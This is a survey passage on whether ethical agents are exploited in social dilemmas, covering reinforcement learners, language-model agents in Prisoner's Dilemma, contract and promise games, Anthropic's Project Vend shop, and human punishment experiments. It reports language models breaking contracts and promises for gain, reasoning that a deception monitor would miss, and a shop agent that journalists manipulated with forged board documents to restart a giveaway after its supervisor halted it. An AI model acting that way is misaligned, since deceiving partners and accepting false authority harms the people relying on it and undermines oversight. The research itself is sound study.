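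This happened because the agent learned only from the penalty. After its partner defects, it scores 0 whether it cooperates or defects, and neither choice makes later penalties harder to avoid, so it can defend itself without penalty but has no incentive to. Since the two moves are tied, the agent's cooperation in every run probably depended partly on how the software broke ties.

This suggests that the harm came from removing the agent's own payoff from its goals, not from the ban itself. Suppose the agent received its ordinary payoff but lost 5 whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated. Against a partner who kept defecting, it would earn 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, so it would defect. After its partner cooperated, it would gain 1 by defecting but lose 5, so it would cooperate. The agent would therefore follow the rule without letting itself be exploited.

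In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, later used a reward of this kind to train Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, over 1,000 episodes against tit for tat. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the other player 0. The penalty was 3. The model trained on its own payoff alone learned to defect. The model trained on payoff plus penalty cooperated and defected about equally often, but it learned to follow the ban on defecting against a player who had just cooperated. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety from exploitation, because the training partner played tit for tat, which is not an exploitative strategy.

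The researchers also trained the model on the deontological penalty alone and then tested it against an opponent that moved at random. It almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, but it mostly defected after the opponent defected. The same kind of reward had left the simpler learner open to exploitation. The language model's prompt also asked for the move that would earn the highest score, which may have led it to defect when the penalty didn't apply. A model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated whatever the opponent did.

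### Games where cheating pays less

An agent's moral rule only partly explains its exploitation, because the same agents did better in two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 5. The selfish agent defected against the four cooperative types in 56–57% of runs and cooperated with them in most of the rest.

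An agent that volunteers alone earns 2, whereas it would have earned 1 by refusing. A selfish agent that expected its partner to defect would therefore volunteer too, so in this game the moral reward and self-interest lead to the same move against a defector.

In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 5 each. A player who hunts a hare earns 4 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter earns 1. The selfish agent exploited others in at most 43% of runs of this game, and doing so was a mistake, because it earned 4 when it could have earned 5 by joining its partner in hunting the stag.

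The early rounds may explain the mistake. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 in the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, so the selfish agent's early rewards favour neither move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against such a partner averages 3 and cooperating averages 2, so the agent learns to defect from the start.

None of these agents could leave a bad partner. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that some moral types steer selfish ones towards cooperation when agents can choose whom to play with.

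### Learners that hit back

An agent can be rewarded for the common good and still protect itself if it has another strategy to switch to. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, wanted an agent that, like tit for tat, is nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable and forgiving. In a more realistic game, however, no single move counts as cooperating or defecting, because whether a step left or right is a betrayal depends on what it leads to.

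Their agent first learns two complete ways of playing by practising against itself. For the cooperative one, each player's reward is the sum of both payoffs, as for the utilitarian agent. For the selfish one, each player's reward is its own payoff. When the agent then meets a stranger, it proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's moves, it simulates how the game would continue from that move and from the move a cooperator would have made. The difference in the partner's expected payoff is what the partner gained by deviating.
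3. It adds these gains to a running debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
5. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

The researchers tested the agent in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board. A player who picks up any coin gains 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The second game was a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores a point gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together by gently hitting the ball back and forth.

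The safety measure compares an agent's score against a selfish opponent with what a selfish agent would have scored in its place. In Coins, an agent that always used the cooperative policy fell short by 58 points and the provokable agent by 16. In Pong, the shortfalls were 18 and 1. When two provokable agents played each other in Coins, they earned 63 each, nearly as much as the 68 earned by two unconditional cooperators and far more than the 2 earned by two selfish agents.

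Measuring betrayal by its effect on payoffs was important. The researchers also tested an agent that switched permanently to selfish play the first time its partner departed from the expected move. When two of these agents played Coins together, each earned only 2, no better than two selfish agents, because they treated harmless differences in style as betrayal.

In Coins, a selfish learner paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it, but one paired with the provokable agent learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. A defector that never learns would still cheat the provokable agent forever in an endless game, because the agent forgives it after each round of punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

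Their method has to know both players' payoffs during training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed this requirement. Their agent observes only its own reward, so it estimates the other player's interests by imagining itself in that player's position. Let Q(s, x, y) be the long-run payoff the agent expects in situation s if it plays x and its partner plays y. The agent learns to predict its partner's response ŷ to each of its own moves x, and then uses two scores:

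- cooperative: Q(s, x, y) + αQ(s, ŷ, x)
- defecting: Q(s, x, y) − αQ(s, ŷ, x)

The second term swaps the players' moves, so it measures what the agent would earn if its partner did x to it. The weight α sets how much this term counts. The method requires both players to have the same actions and the same ordering of payoffs, but the amounts can differ. The agent cooperates until its partner's moves have reduced its payoff by more than a set amount, compared with the moves it would have made in the partner's place. It then follows the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps before cooperating again.

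Morri and colleagues tested an agent with only its cooperative policy and with the ability to switch between its two policies. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of 3 each for mutual cooperation, against an opponent that learned selfishly by a standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With only the cooperative policy, the agent earned 0.7 a round and its opponent 3.7. When the agent could switch, the two players together earned 5.99 of a possible 6, which required both to cooperate almost all the time, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or was still learning both policies during the game.

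Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Players can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. The switching agent tried to zap its opponent about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative agent. The opponent cleaned somewhat more, but the pair's total reward averaged 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the cooperative one, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. These averages come from only five runs with a wide spread, so it is uncertain whether the switching agent really did worse than the cooperative one. Still, punishment can do little for players whose main difficulty is working out who should clean and who should pick.

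The two designs also differ ethically. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent retaliates by acting selfishly for a while, whereas the minus sign in the newer method makes the agent try to lower its partner's payoff. A rule against harming others could forbid the newer method while still allowing temporary selfishness.

### Generous machines among selfish people

An artificial agent may be generous because its designers hope that people will follow its example. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated this with 1,024 players representing people, whose only trait was a probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher payoffs left more descendants. In each public goods game, a central player and four neighbours could each contribute 1, and the total was multiplied by r. The researchers replaced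 a share ρ of the neighbours with AI agents.

Without AI agents, a player benefits from contributing only when r is at least 5, the size of the group. In one version of the simulation, all AI agents had to contribute. This raised total cooperation in proportion to their number, but the other players were no more willing to contribute than before. A player who withholds its contribution saves 1 and loses r/5 however many of its neighbours contribute, so neighbours who contribute raise everyone's payoff without changing the player's best choice.

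In another version, each player controlled how often the AI agents around it contributed. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* says they "offloaded" cooperation onto the machines, and concludes that giving people control backfired. That overstates the result of the original simulations, where players contributed no less than they would have without AI agents, but now also benefited from the agents' contributions.

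Only agents that copied the central player made that player more cooperative. With k neighbours, of whom a share ρ are copying agents, a player who contributes brings in ρk further contributions. Its own share of the result is r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1), so contributing pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

With four neighbours, r must exceed 5 for contributing to give the higher payoff. This threshold falls to 2.5 if one neighbour is a copying agent, to about 1.7 if two are, and to 1 if all four are. The simulations matched the formula.

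Like tit for tat, the copying agents make help conditional, but the model gives them the unusual advantage of matching the central player's behaviour perfectly and at once, without being cheated first. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents would make mistakes. Each game also counts only for the central player. In a real group with several people, an agent could not copy both someone who contributes and someone who doesn't. Because the model doesn't track the mandated agents' payoffs, it also doesn't show how much they lose by contributing. If each of them worked for an owner, the owner would bear that loss.

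Some evidence suggests that people respond to machines similarly. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants played social dilemmas with language-model agents after exchanging messages. The researchers gave the agents a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from participants as other people did, so unconditional cooperation failed here too. But the fair agents, like the human participants, sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, so an agent that must keep its word could not copy them exactly.

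### A simulation in which the unethical lose

Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020), in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, unethical agents did better at first but ended up much poorer than ethical ones. The agents did not learn. Each had a fixed level of ethics between 0 and 1 and interacted with its neighbours on a grid.

In 95% of interactions, two agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, in which they could cooperate to any degree. In the other 5%, one agent could either give a neighbour 20 units or steal 20 from it, and the agent's level of ethics was the probability that it would give. Eighty percent of the population then heard what the agent had done. In one setting, each agent that heard of a theft lowered its opinion of the thief by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each that heard of a gift raised its opinion of the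 giver by 0.01.

In this setting, with 250 agents at five levels of ethics, the ethical agents overtook the unethical ones after 88 rounds. This took 54 rounds when gifts and thefts had larger effects on opinions, and 165 when they had smaller effects. After 1,500 rounds, an agent's wealth rose steeply with its level of ethics.

Most of this follows from how the agents treat one another in the donation game. An agent cooperates there according to what its neighbours think of its partner, whatever its own level of ethics, so even a habitual thief is generous to agents with good reputations. Each round, an agent has a 5% chance to take or give 20 units, so one that always steals gains 1 unit a round on average and one that always gives loses 1, a difference of 2. But each agent also plays about 1.9 donation games a round and can receive up to 5 units in each, so a perfect reputation brings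 in 9.5 units a round more than the worst one. Leaving aside gifts and thefts received, the ethical agent therefore earns more once its reputation is about 0.2 higher than the thief's.

If hardly anyone heard about the thefts, or if agents ignored what they heard, the thief would keep its lead of 2. The selfish learners that Tennant and colleagues trained played one partner at a time, and no third party could punish them.

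Hegde and colleagues also set the rules for who gets robbed. Thieves rob rich neighbours they think badly of, and donors give to poor neighbours they think well of. Ethical agents are liked, so they are less likely to be robbed. In the games earlier in this section, by contrast, the trusting partner gets cheated because it keeps cooperating.

The unethical agents in this simulation also serve their own interests poorly. They steal at a fixed rate even when this ruins them, whereas an agent that cheated only when it would benefit from it would consider its reputation. Such an agent would give while 80% of the population was listening and steal when it expected nobody to find out. Hegde and colleagues suggest future work on agents that adjust their ethics based on experience, for instance by reinforcement learning.

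## Are language-model agents exploited, and do they exploit others?

The learning agents in the last section got their habits from the games they played. A language model applies habits from earlier training to whatever situation its prompt describes, so researchers have to test it with a cheat to find out how it treats one. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* describes a May 2025 test of this kind on nine models. All nine are now old, and later models may behave differently.

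### Older models facing a constant defector

Each model played the head of a company or a partner in a joint venture, and dealt with the same counterpart month after month. In one setting, two companies sell a household cleaner advertised as environmentally safe, and each month choose between a safe formula and a cheaper, harmful one. If 88 people want the cleaner and both companies use the safe formula, each gets 44 customers. If only one uses the harmful formula, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both use it, journalists notice and each gets 30. The other two settings concerned users' privacy and a signed contract to pool earnings. Each setting also had a public goods version, in which the players chose how much to contribute. The prompts gave the models no goal.

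The counterpart was a fixed program that either always cooperated or always defected. The researchers ran every combination of game, setting and counterpart five times per model, both with and without a risk of bankruptcy. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the percentage of its money it contributed in the public goods game, both averaged across the three moral settings.

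| Model | Dilemma, with cooperator | Dilemma, with defector | Public goods, with cooperator | Public goods, with defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 54 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 44 | 92 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61 | 15 | 98 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 27 | 86 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 28 | 5 | 77 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 78 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 9 |
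| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 5 |

GPT-4o-mini was the easiest to exploit, because it treated the defector almost as well as the cooperator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet retaliated most clearly. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the defector gained little from them, but they exploited the partner that always cooperated. When the researchers paired four of the models with one another in the cleaner business, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed fairly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 rarely cooperated with anyone.

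The joint venture comes closest to showing an agent that loses by keeping its word. In the public goods version, the partners had promised to report their true earnings, pay them into a pool and split the pool equally. If a model earned 93 and reported all of it while its partner reported nothing, the model got back 46.5. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini kept reporting all or nearly all of their earnings, even though monthly statements showed that the partner was cheating.

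A firm commitment to contracts probably doesn't explain this. The Prisoner's Dilemma version used the same contract but listed "report zero earnings" as one of two options. Against the same defector, GPT-4o reported honestly in about 9% of rounds and o3-mini in about 3%. The researchers suggest that listing the dishonest option may have made it look legitimate.

The risk of going out of business also led some models to defect against cooperative partners. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in every round, but in only 2% of rounds when a monthly profit below 20 would have put its company out of business.

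### Breaking contracts with partners that keep them

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested three much newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. In the test scenario, a caterer agrees to deliver pizza, pasta and soup in five separate weeks, and a customer agrees to pay in the weeks before, between and after the deliveries. Ingredient prices can change and food can spoil. Nobody enforces the contract, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff.

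The models' partners were programs, each following one of three rules:

- The complier maximises its own payoff among the plans that keep the contract with a probability of at least 95%, assuming that the other side keeps it too.
- The conditional complier does the same until it sees the other side break the contract, and then stops paying or delivering.
- The exploiter never pays or delivers anything.

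The complier is an agent with an ethical constraint. The conditional complier has the same constraint plus a defence, and the researchers used it as the benchmark for how much a rule-keeping agent can earn. They prepared 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games, 1,620 of them between two of the programs. The next table shows the results when the partner was a conditional complier.

| | Broke contract first, as customer | Payoff as customer | Broke contract first, as supplier | Payoff as supplier |
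|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | 347 | 42% of games | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 | 16% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 366 | 29% | 55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 344 | 3% | 49 |

As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more than the benchmark by breaking contracts in up to 42% of games. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate of all as a customer, breaking contracts in 90% of games. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, which is when any deal made in instalments is most vulnerable. Its partner still received the earlier payments, so the partner lost much less than it would have to a constant defector.

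The models broke contracts about as often when a supplier had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when it had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the cheating. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

The models also retaliated against the exploiter, breaking the contract in 89.5–100% of the relevant games after it had done so. This measure is generous because it counts late retaliation the same as immediate retaliation. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 retaliated in every game, but by the time it stopped it had lost an average of 19.6 out of starting capital of 20 or 40. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing, while the complier, which never retaliates, lost 28.4. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 was the supplier that dishonest customers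 exploited most, and it also cheated honest customers most often.

### Broken promises and misplaced trust

Agents often just announce what they intend to do, without a contract that sets out what each side owes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, examined how nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treat such announcements. One of their six games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal is worth 5 to the person who eats it and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gains 3. If one person switches to the expensive meal, that person gains 6.8 and everyone else gains only 1.8. If everyone switches, each gains 2.

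Each model made a single decision, knowing what it had supposedly promised to do and what the others had promised. The models broke 56.6% of these promises. Many of the broken promises hurt nobody, since in some games an agent can gain by changing its plan without making the group worse off. When a model could gain by breaking its promise, it did so 38% of the time if the gain came at the group's expense and 73% of the time if it did not harm the group.

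These rates measure how willing the models were to exploit others under particular instructions. The researchers wrote the promises and told each model to maximise its payout, and the other players existed only as text in the prompt. The models' explanations are more informative. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, most of that reasoning showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking a promise. A monitor that looks for talk of deception would miss much of this behaviour.

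In a second experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Lie*) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play against each other in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, wrote its own public announcement and then chose an action. The researchers tested 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 trials of each.

In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap was present in all ten rounds. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, as if relying on their announcements, while GPT and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced.

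Llama did worse with more information. When it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcement, its average payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. It could have earned about 2 by ordering the expensive meal every time. It did badly because it trusted announcements that the others could make without penalty. Llama could have followed a rule against lying without believing them.

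Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum for a cooperating group, while five GPT agents earned 2.00. A developer who tested Llama only with copies of itself would have concluded that it was doing well. The same is true of the moral learners that Tennant and colleagues trained. The Llama group broke 98% of its promises, but this did no harm because its members announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. The rate of broken promises is therefore a poor guide to who is exploiting whom. Llama's losses also varied by game. They were largest in the diner's dilemma, and in the public goods game the gap between the lone agent and the majority was at most 0.45.

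### Free riders in groups and populations

Some agents lose by giving more than the group needs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players, each with 40 units, had ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a shared pool. Each player could pay in 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining money with probability p. If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is best for the group only when p is above one half.

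The five models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most paid about 20 units whatever the risk, and four paid about as much even when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. When asked separately, several correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but this hardly affected what they paid.

Grok was the most generous, contributing about 35 of its 40 units when it played with copies of itself. Since all players share the same pool and the same risk, whoever contributes less always ends up with more, except when a catastrophe is certain. Every other model earned more than Grok when they played together, and most contributed less as the number of Grok players rose. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units.

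Much of what Grok paid in helped nobody. When it played with five programs that always paid the maximum, it paid in another 16.2 units after the pool was full. The prompt showed each player's past payments but not the running total, so Grok may have failed to add them up. Either way, an agent that cared about the group's welfare would have had no reason to make these payments. But Grok's high payments did sometimes help others, as one Grok player usually enabled five Qwen3 players to reach the target.

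Qwen3 usually paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the tenth. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the group's target when it played with copies of itself, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen3 player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 came out ahead of its partners by paying less, though it doesn't seem to have planned this. In games with copies of itself, it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't.

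Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to simulate users who copy more successful agents. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3 did best, and at a risk of 90% groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups whose models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini, the exact fair-sharer, did best at moderate and high risk. In a small population, an agent can win by lowering its neighbours' payoffs more than its own. In a larger population, it also competes with agents in other groups, whose payoffs it has not lowered.

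In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some for a user who wanted to help the group and some for a selfish user. The models then turned these strategies into 9,216 programs for three games. In a simulated population of 512 users, those who earned less tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more.

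In groups of 64, users with selfish programs made up 81–91% of the population by the end, and total payoffs were 4–23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, cooperative programs made up 40% of the population in the public goods game and 56% in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Part of the difference arises because contributions to the public good were doubled and shared equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then do very well.

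The cooperative programs differed in how easily others could exploit them. In the four-player public goods game, Gemini's typical program contributed only if all three other players had contributed in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's typical programs followed a rule closer to contributing if at least one other player had. Two such programs could therefore keep contributing alongside two free riders, who would take all the gain.

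### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

People have also exploited a language-model agent outside these games. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money.

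Charging full price would have broken no moral rule, so ethics does not explain these losses. Anthropic suggested that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Poor business sense also cost it money. It priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, which benefited customers. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, though in that case nobody exploited the agent.

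*Project Vend: Phase Two* (2025) reports that Anthropic's shop became mostly profitable with newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built on the same kind of model did little to protect the soft-hearted agent, and clear procedures helped more.

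Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal described a harsher test in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Journalists persuaded a similar agent to cut its prices to zero, and when its AI supervisor stopped the giveaway, they used forged board documents to restart it. The agent was exploitable partly because it accepted false claims about who was in charge.

Bargaining remained a weakness in later models. When Sajja and Zimmermann had their three models negotiate catering contracts with each other, 15% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal. Almost all of these came from settings with very unpredictable supplies, where the models did not add clauses for shortages, so a model can lose from a contract even when both sides honour it.

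### What the games leave out

The shop's customers argued, invented stories and came back with new requests, but agents in most of the games could send only a move or a short announcement. Those agents also had no courts, could not switch partners, and had few ways to punish a cheat or express guilt. A model that withholds a final payment in a simulated catering business might pay if the supplier could sue or warn other suppliers.

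The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* reports that paraphrasing two of its scenarios changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But Huynh and colleagues found much larger effects in two of their five models. One rewording reduced Grok's average payment from 35 units to 21, which would have removed most of the excess that others benefited from. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3's payment from 18 to 35. The other three models barely changed in either case. A label such as "easily exploited" may therefore apply to a model only under a particular prompt.

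When Huynh and colleagues replaced moral language such as "disaster" with neutral terms, most models still paid in at zero risk. When they also stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payment fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, though Grok still paid 37. Much of the apparent generosity in these games may therefore reflect an assumption about what the user wants, which the user can correct with a one-sentence instruction.

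Sajja and Zimmermann found that first breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games when models were told not to break a contract first, or told that they would deal with the same partner again. But the models then earned less, and as suppliers they earned well below the rule-keeping benchmark. An agent's owner therefore has a financial reason to leave out such an instruction, as long as the agent's partners cannot tell whether it was given.

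## When does punishment deter exploiters, and who pays for it?

An agent's owner has no financial reason to let it cheat if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose cheating gains g, the fine is F, and d is the chance that others detect the cheating and impose the fine. A selfish agent that maximises its average payoff will stop cheating if

dF > g.

In the donation game, where cheating gains 1, the fine has to be more than 2 if others detect only half of all defections.

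Many experiments on punishment use a public goods game with four players. Each player starts a round with 20 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gives up a return of only 8, and so gains 12 by free riding. The free rider ends with 44 and the other three with 24 each.

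Suppose the others can then buy punishment points for 1 token each, and each point removes 3 tokens from the free rider. They must spend 4 tokens to cancel the gain of 12, and a fifth token to make free riding worse than contributing. If they detect free riding only half the time, the fine has to exceed 24 tokens, which takes more than 8 points. If they detect it less than 27% of the time, the fine would have to exceed 44 tokens, everything the free rider has.

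Four points also leave the free rider ahead of its victims, with 32 tokens against their average of 22.7. This doesn't matter if the free rider only compares its own options. But where agents copy whoever earns most, as in the evolutionary models described earlier, free riding will keep spreading unless the others spend 8 points, which leaves the free rider with 20 tokens and the others with an average of 21.3.

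### Experiments with people

If everyone were selfish, nobody would pay to punish others, and free riders would ignore the threat. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction with 112 students at the University of Zurich, who played the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

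Some students stayed in the same group of four, while the others changed groups every round and so could hardly expect to benefit from reforming anyone. Players could not link contributions across rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
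|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions stayed high even in the last round, when punishing could no longer benefit the punisher, so players evidently expected others to punish anyway. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of that player's earnings for the round. Players in these groups who were punished after contributing less than the maximum raised their next contribution in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

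In the early rounds, groups earned less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round, while changing groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds. The threat of punishment costs a group little once everybody believes it, but the group first has to give up some earnings to make it believable.

People who can avoid such groups may still come to join them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and one without. In the sanctioning group, members could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. Participants were reluctant to join it at first, but 93% had done so by the last round. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the group without sanctions contributed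 3.2 and earned 41.9. Because members of the sanctioning group could also reward each other, punishment may not fully explain the difference.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of the cities, the result met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the higher earnings of the sanctioning group could have been due to chance.

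The benefits of punishment also depend heavily on the details of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything). In a second wave, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44% fall to a 29% rise, depending on the setting.

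Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of how well punishment worked. Longer games helped only if players could talk. The damage a punisher could do per token, which matters so much in the worked example, had almost no predictive value. Alsobay and colleagues asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to forecast the results of the second wave, and none did better than the study's statistical model. A designer should therefore test a system of sanctions in its intended setting before relying on it.

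### The second-order free rider problem

Return to the worked example and suppose that A keeps its tokens while B, C and D contribute. B and C spend 2 tokens each on punishing A, and D spends nothing. A ends with 32 tokens, B and C with 22 each, and D with 24. D is a second-order free rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others. Deterrence can then collapse as follows:

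1. D earns 2 more than B and C, and benefits just as much as they do if A reforms.
2. Agents that copy higher earners, or learn from their own payoffs, therefore stop punishing.
3. The remaining punishers each have to pay more, so more of them stop.
4. The fine falls below 12, free riding becomes profitable again, and D loses along with everyone else.

The problem is less severe in a group that stays together. If punishment turns A into a contributor, each of the others gains 8 tokens in every later round, so even an agent that pays all 4 tokens for the punishment recovers them in one round. It would still earn more if someone else paid. In a group that breaks up after each round, the punisher recovers nothing unless its reputation for punishing protects it later. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) suggests that punishment may have evolved because of this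 protection, in settings where others can learn about recent punishments.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people inclined to free ride punished low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators did, and contributed more themselves when threatened with punishment. The burden of deterrence therefore need not fall only on ethical people. But a selfish program in a single encounter has no reason to punish, so among programs the burden may well fall on the ethical ones.

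### Paying for enforcement

One remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish. But punishing them also leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent can again leave the job to others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) also point out in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* that when nobody cheats, an agent that would punish cheats behaves exactly like one that wouldn't. Agents unwilling to punish can therefore become common without anyone noticing until a cheat arrives.

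Agents can instead agree to punish only if enough of them join in, so that nobody bears the whole burden. Suppose B, C and D will punish A only if all three take part. If D refuses, A goes unpunished, and D loses 8 in every round in which punishment would have made A contribute. D's share of the burden is at most 2, so it should join. But one stubborn or careless agent can protect A by refusing. If only two punishers are required, no single agent can block the punishment, but D can again leave the burden to B and C.

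The agents must also keep their promises to punish, and the language models in the previous section often did not follow the plans they announced. Still, Alsobay and colleagues suggest that coordination may be one reason communication made punishment more effective in their experiment.

A group can also pay a central enforcer in advance, as citizens pay taxes for a police force. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 238 students in Vienna, in groups of 12 to 14 that played 50 rounds. A player could contribute 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and shared among the other players. In each round, players chose one of four options:

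- a game without punishment;
- a game in which a contributor could pay 0.5 to take 1 from each free rider;
- a game in which players could pay 0.5 into a punishment pool before anyone knew who would free ride;
- not taking part, for a small fixed payment.

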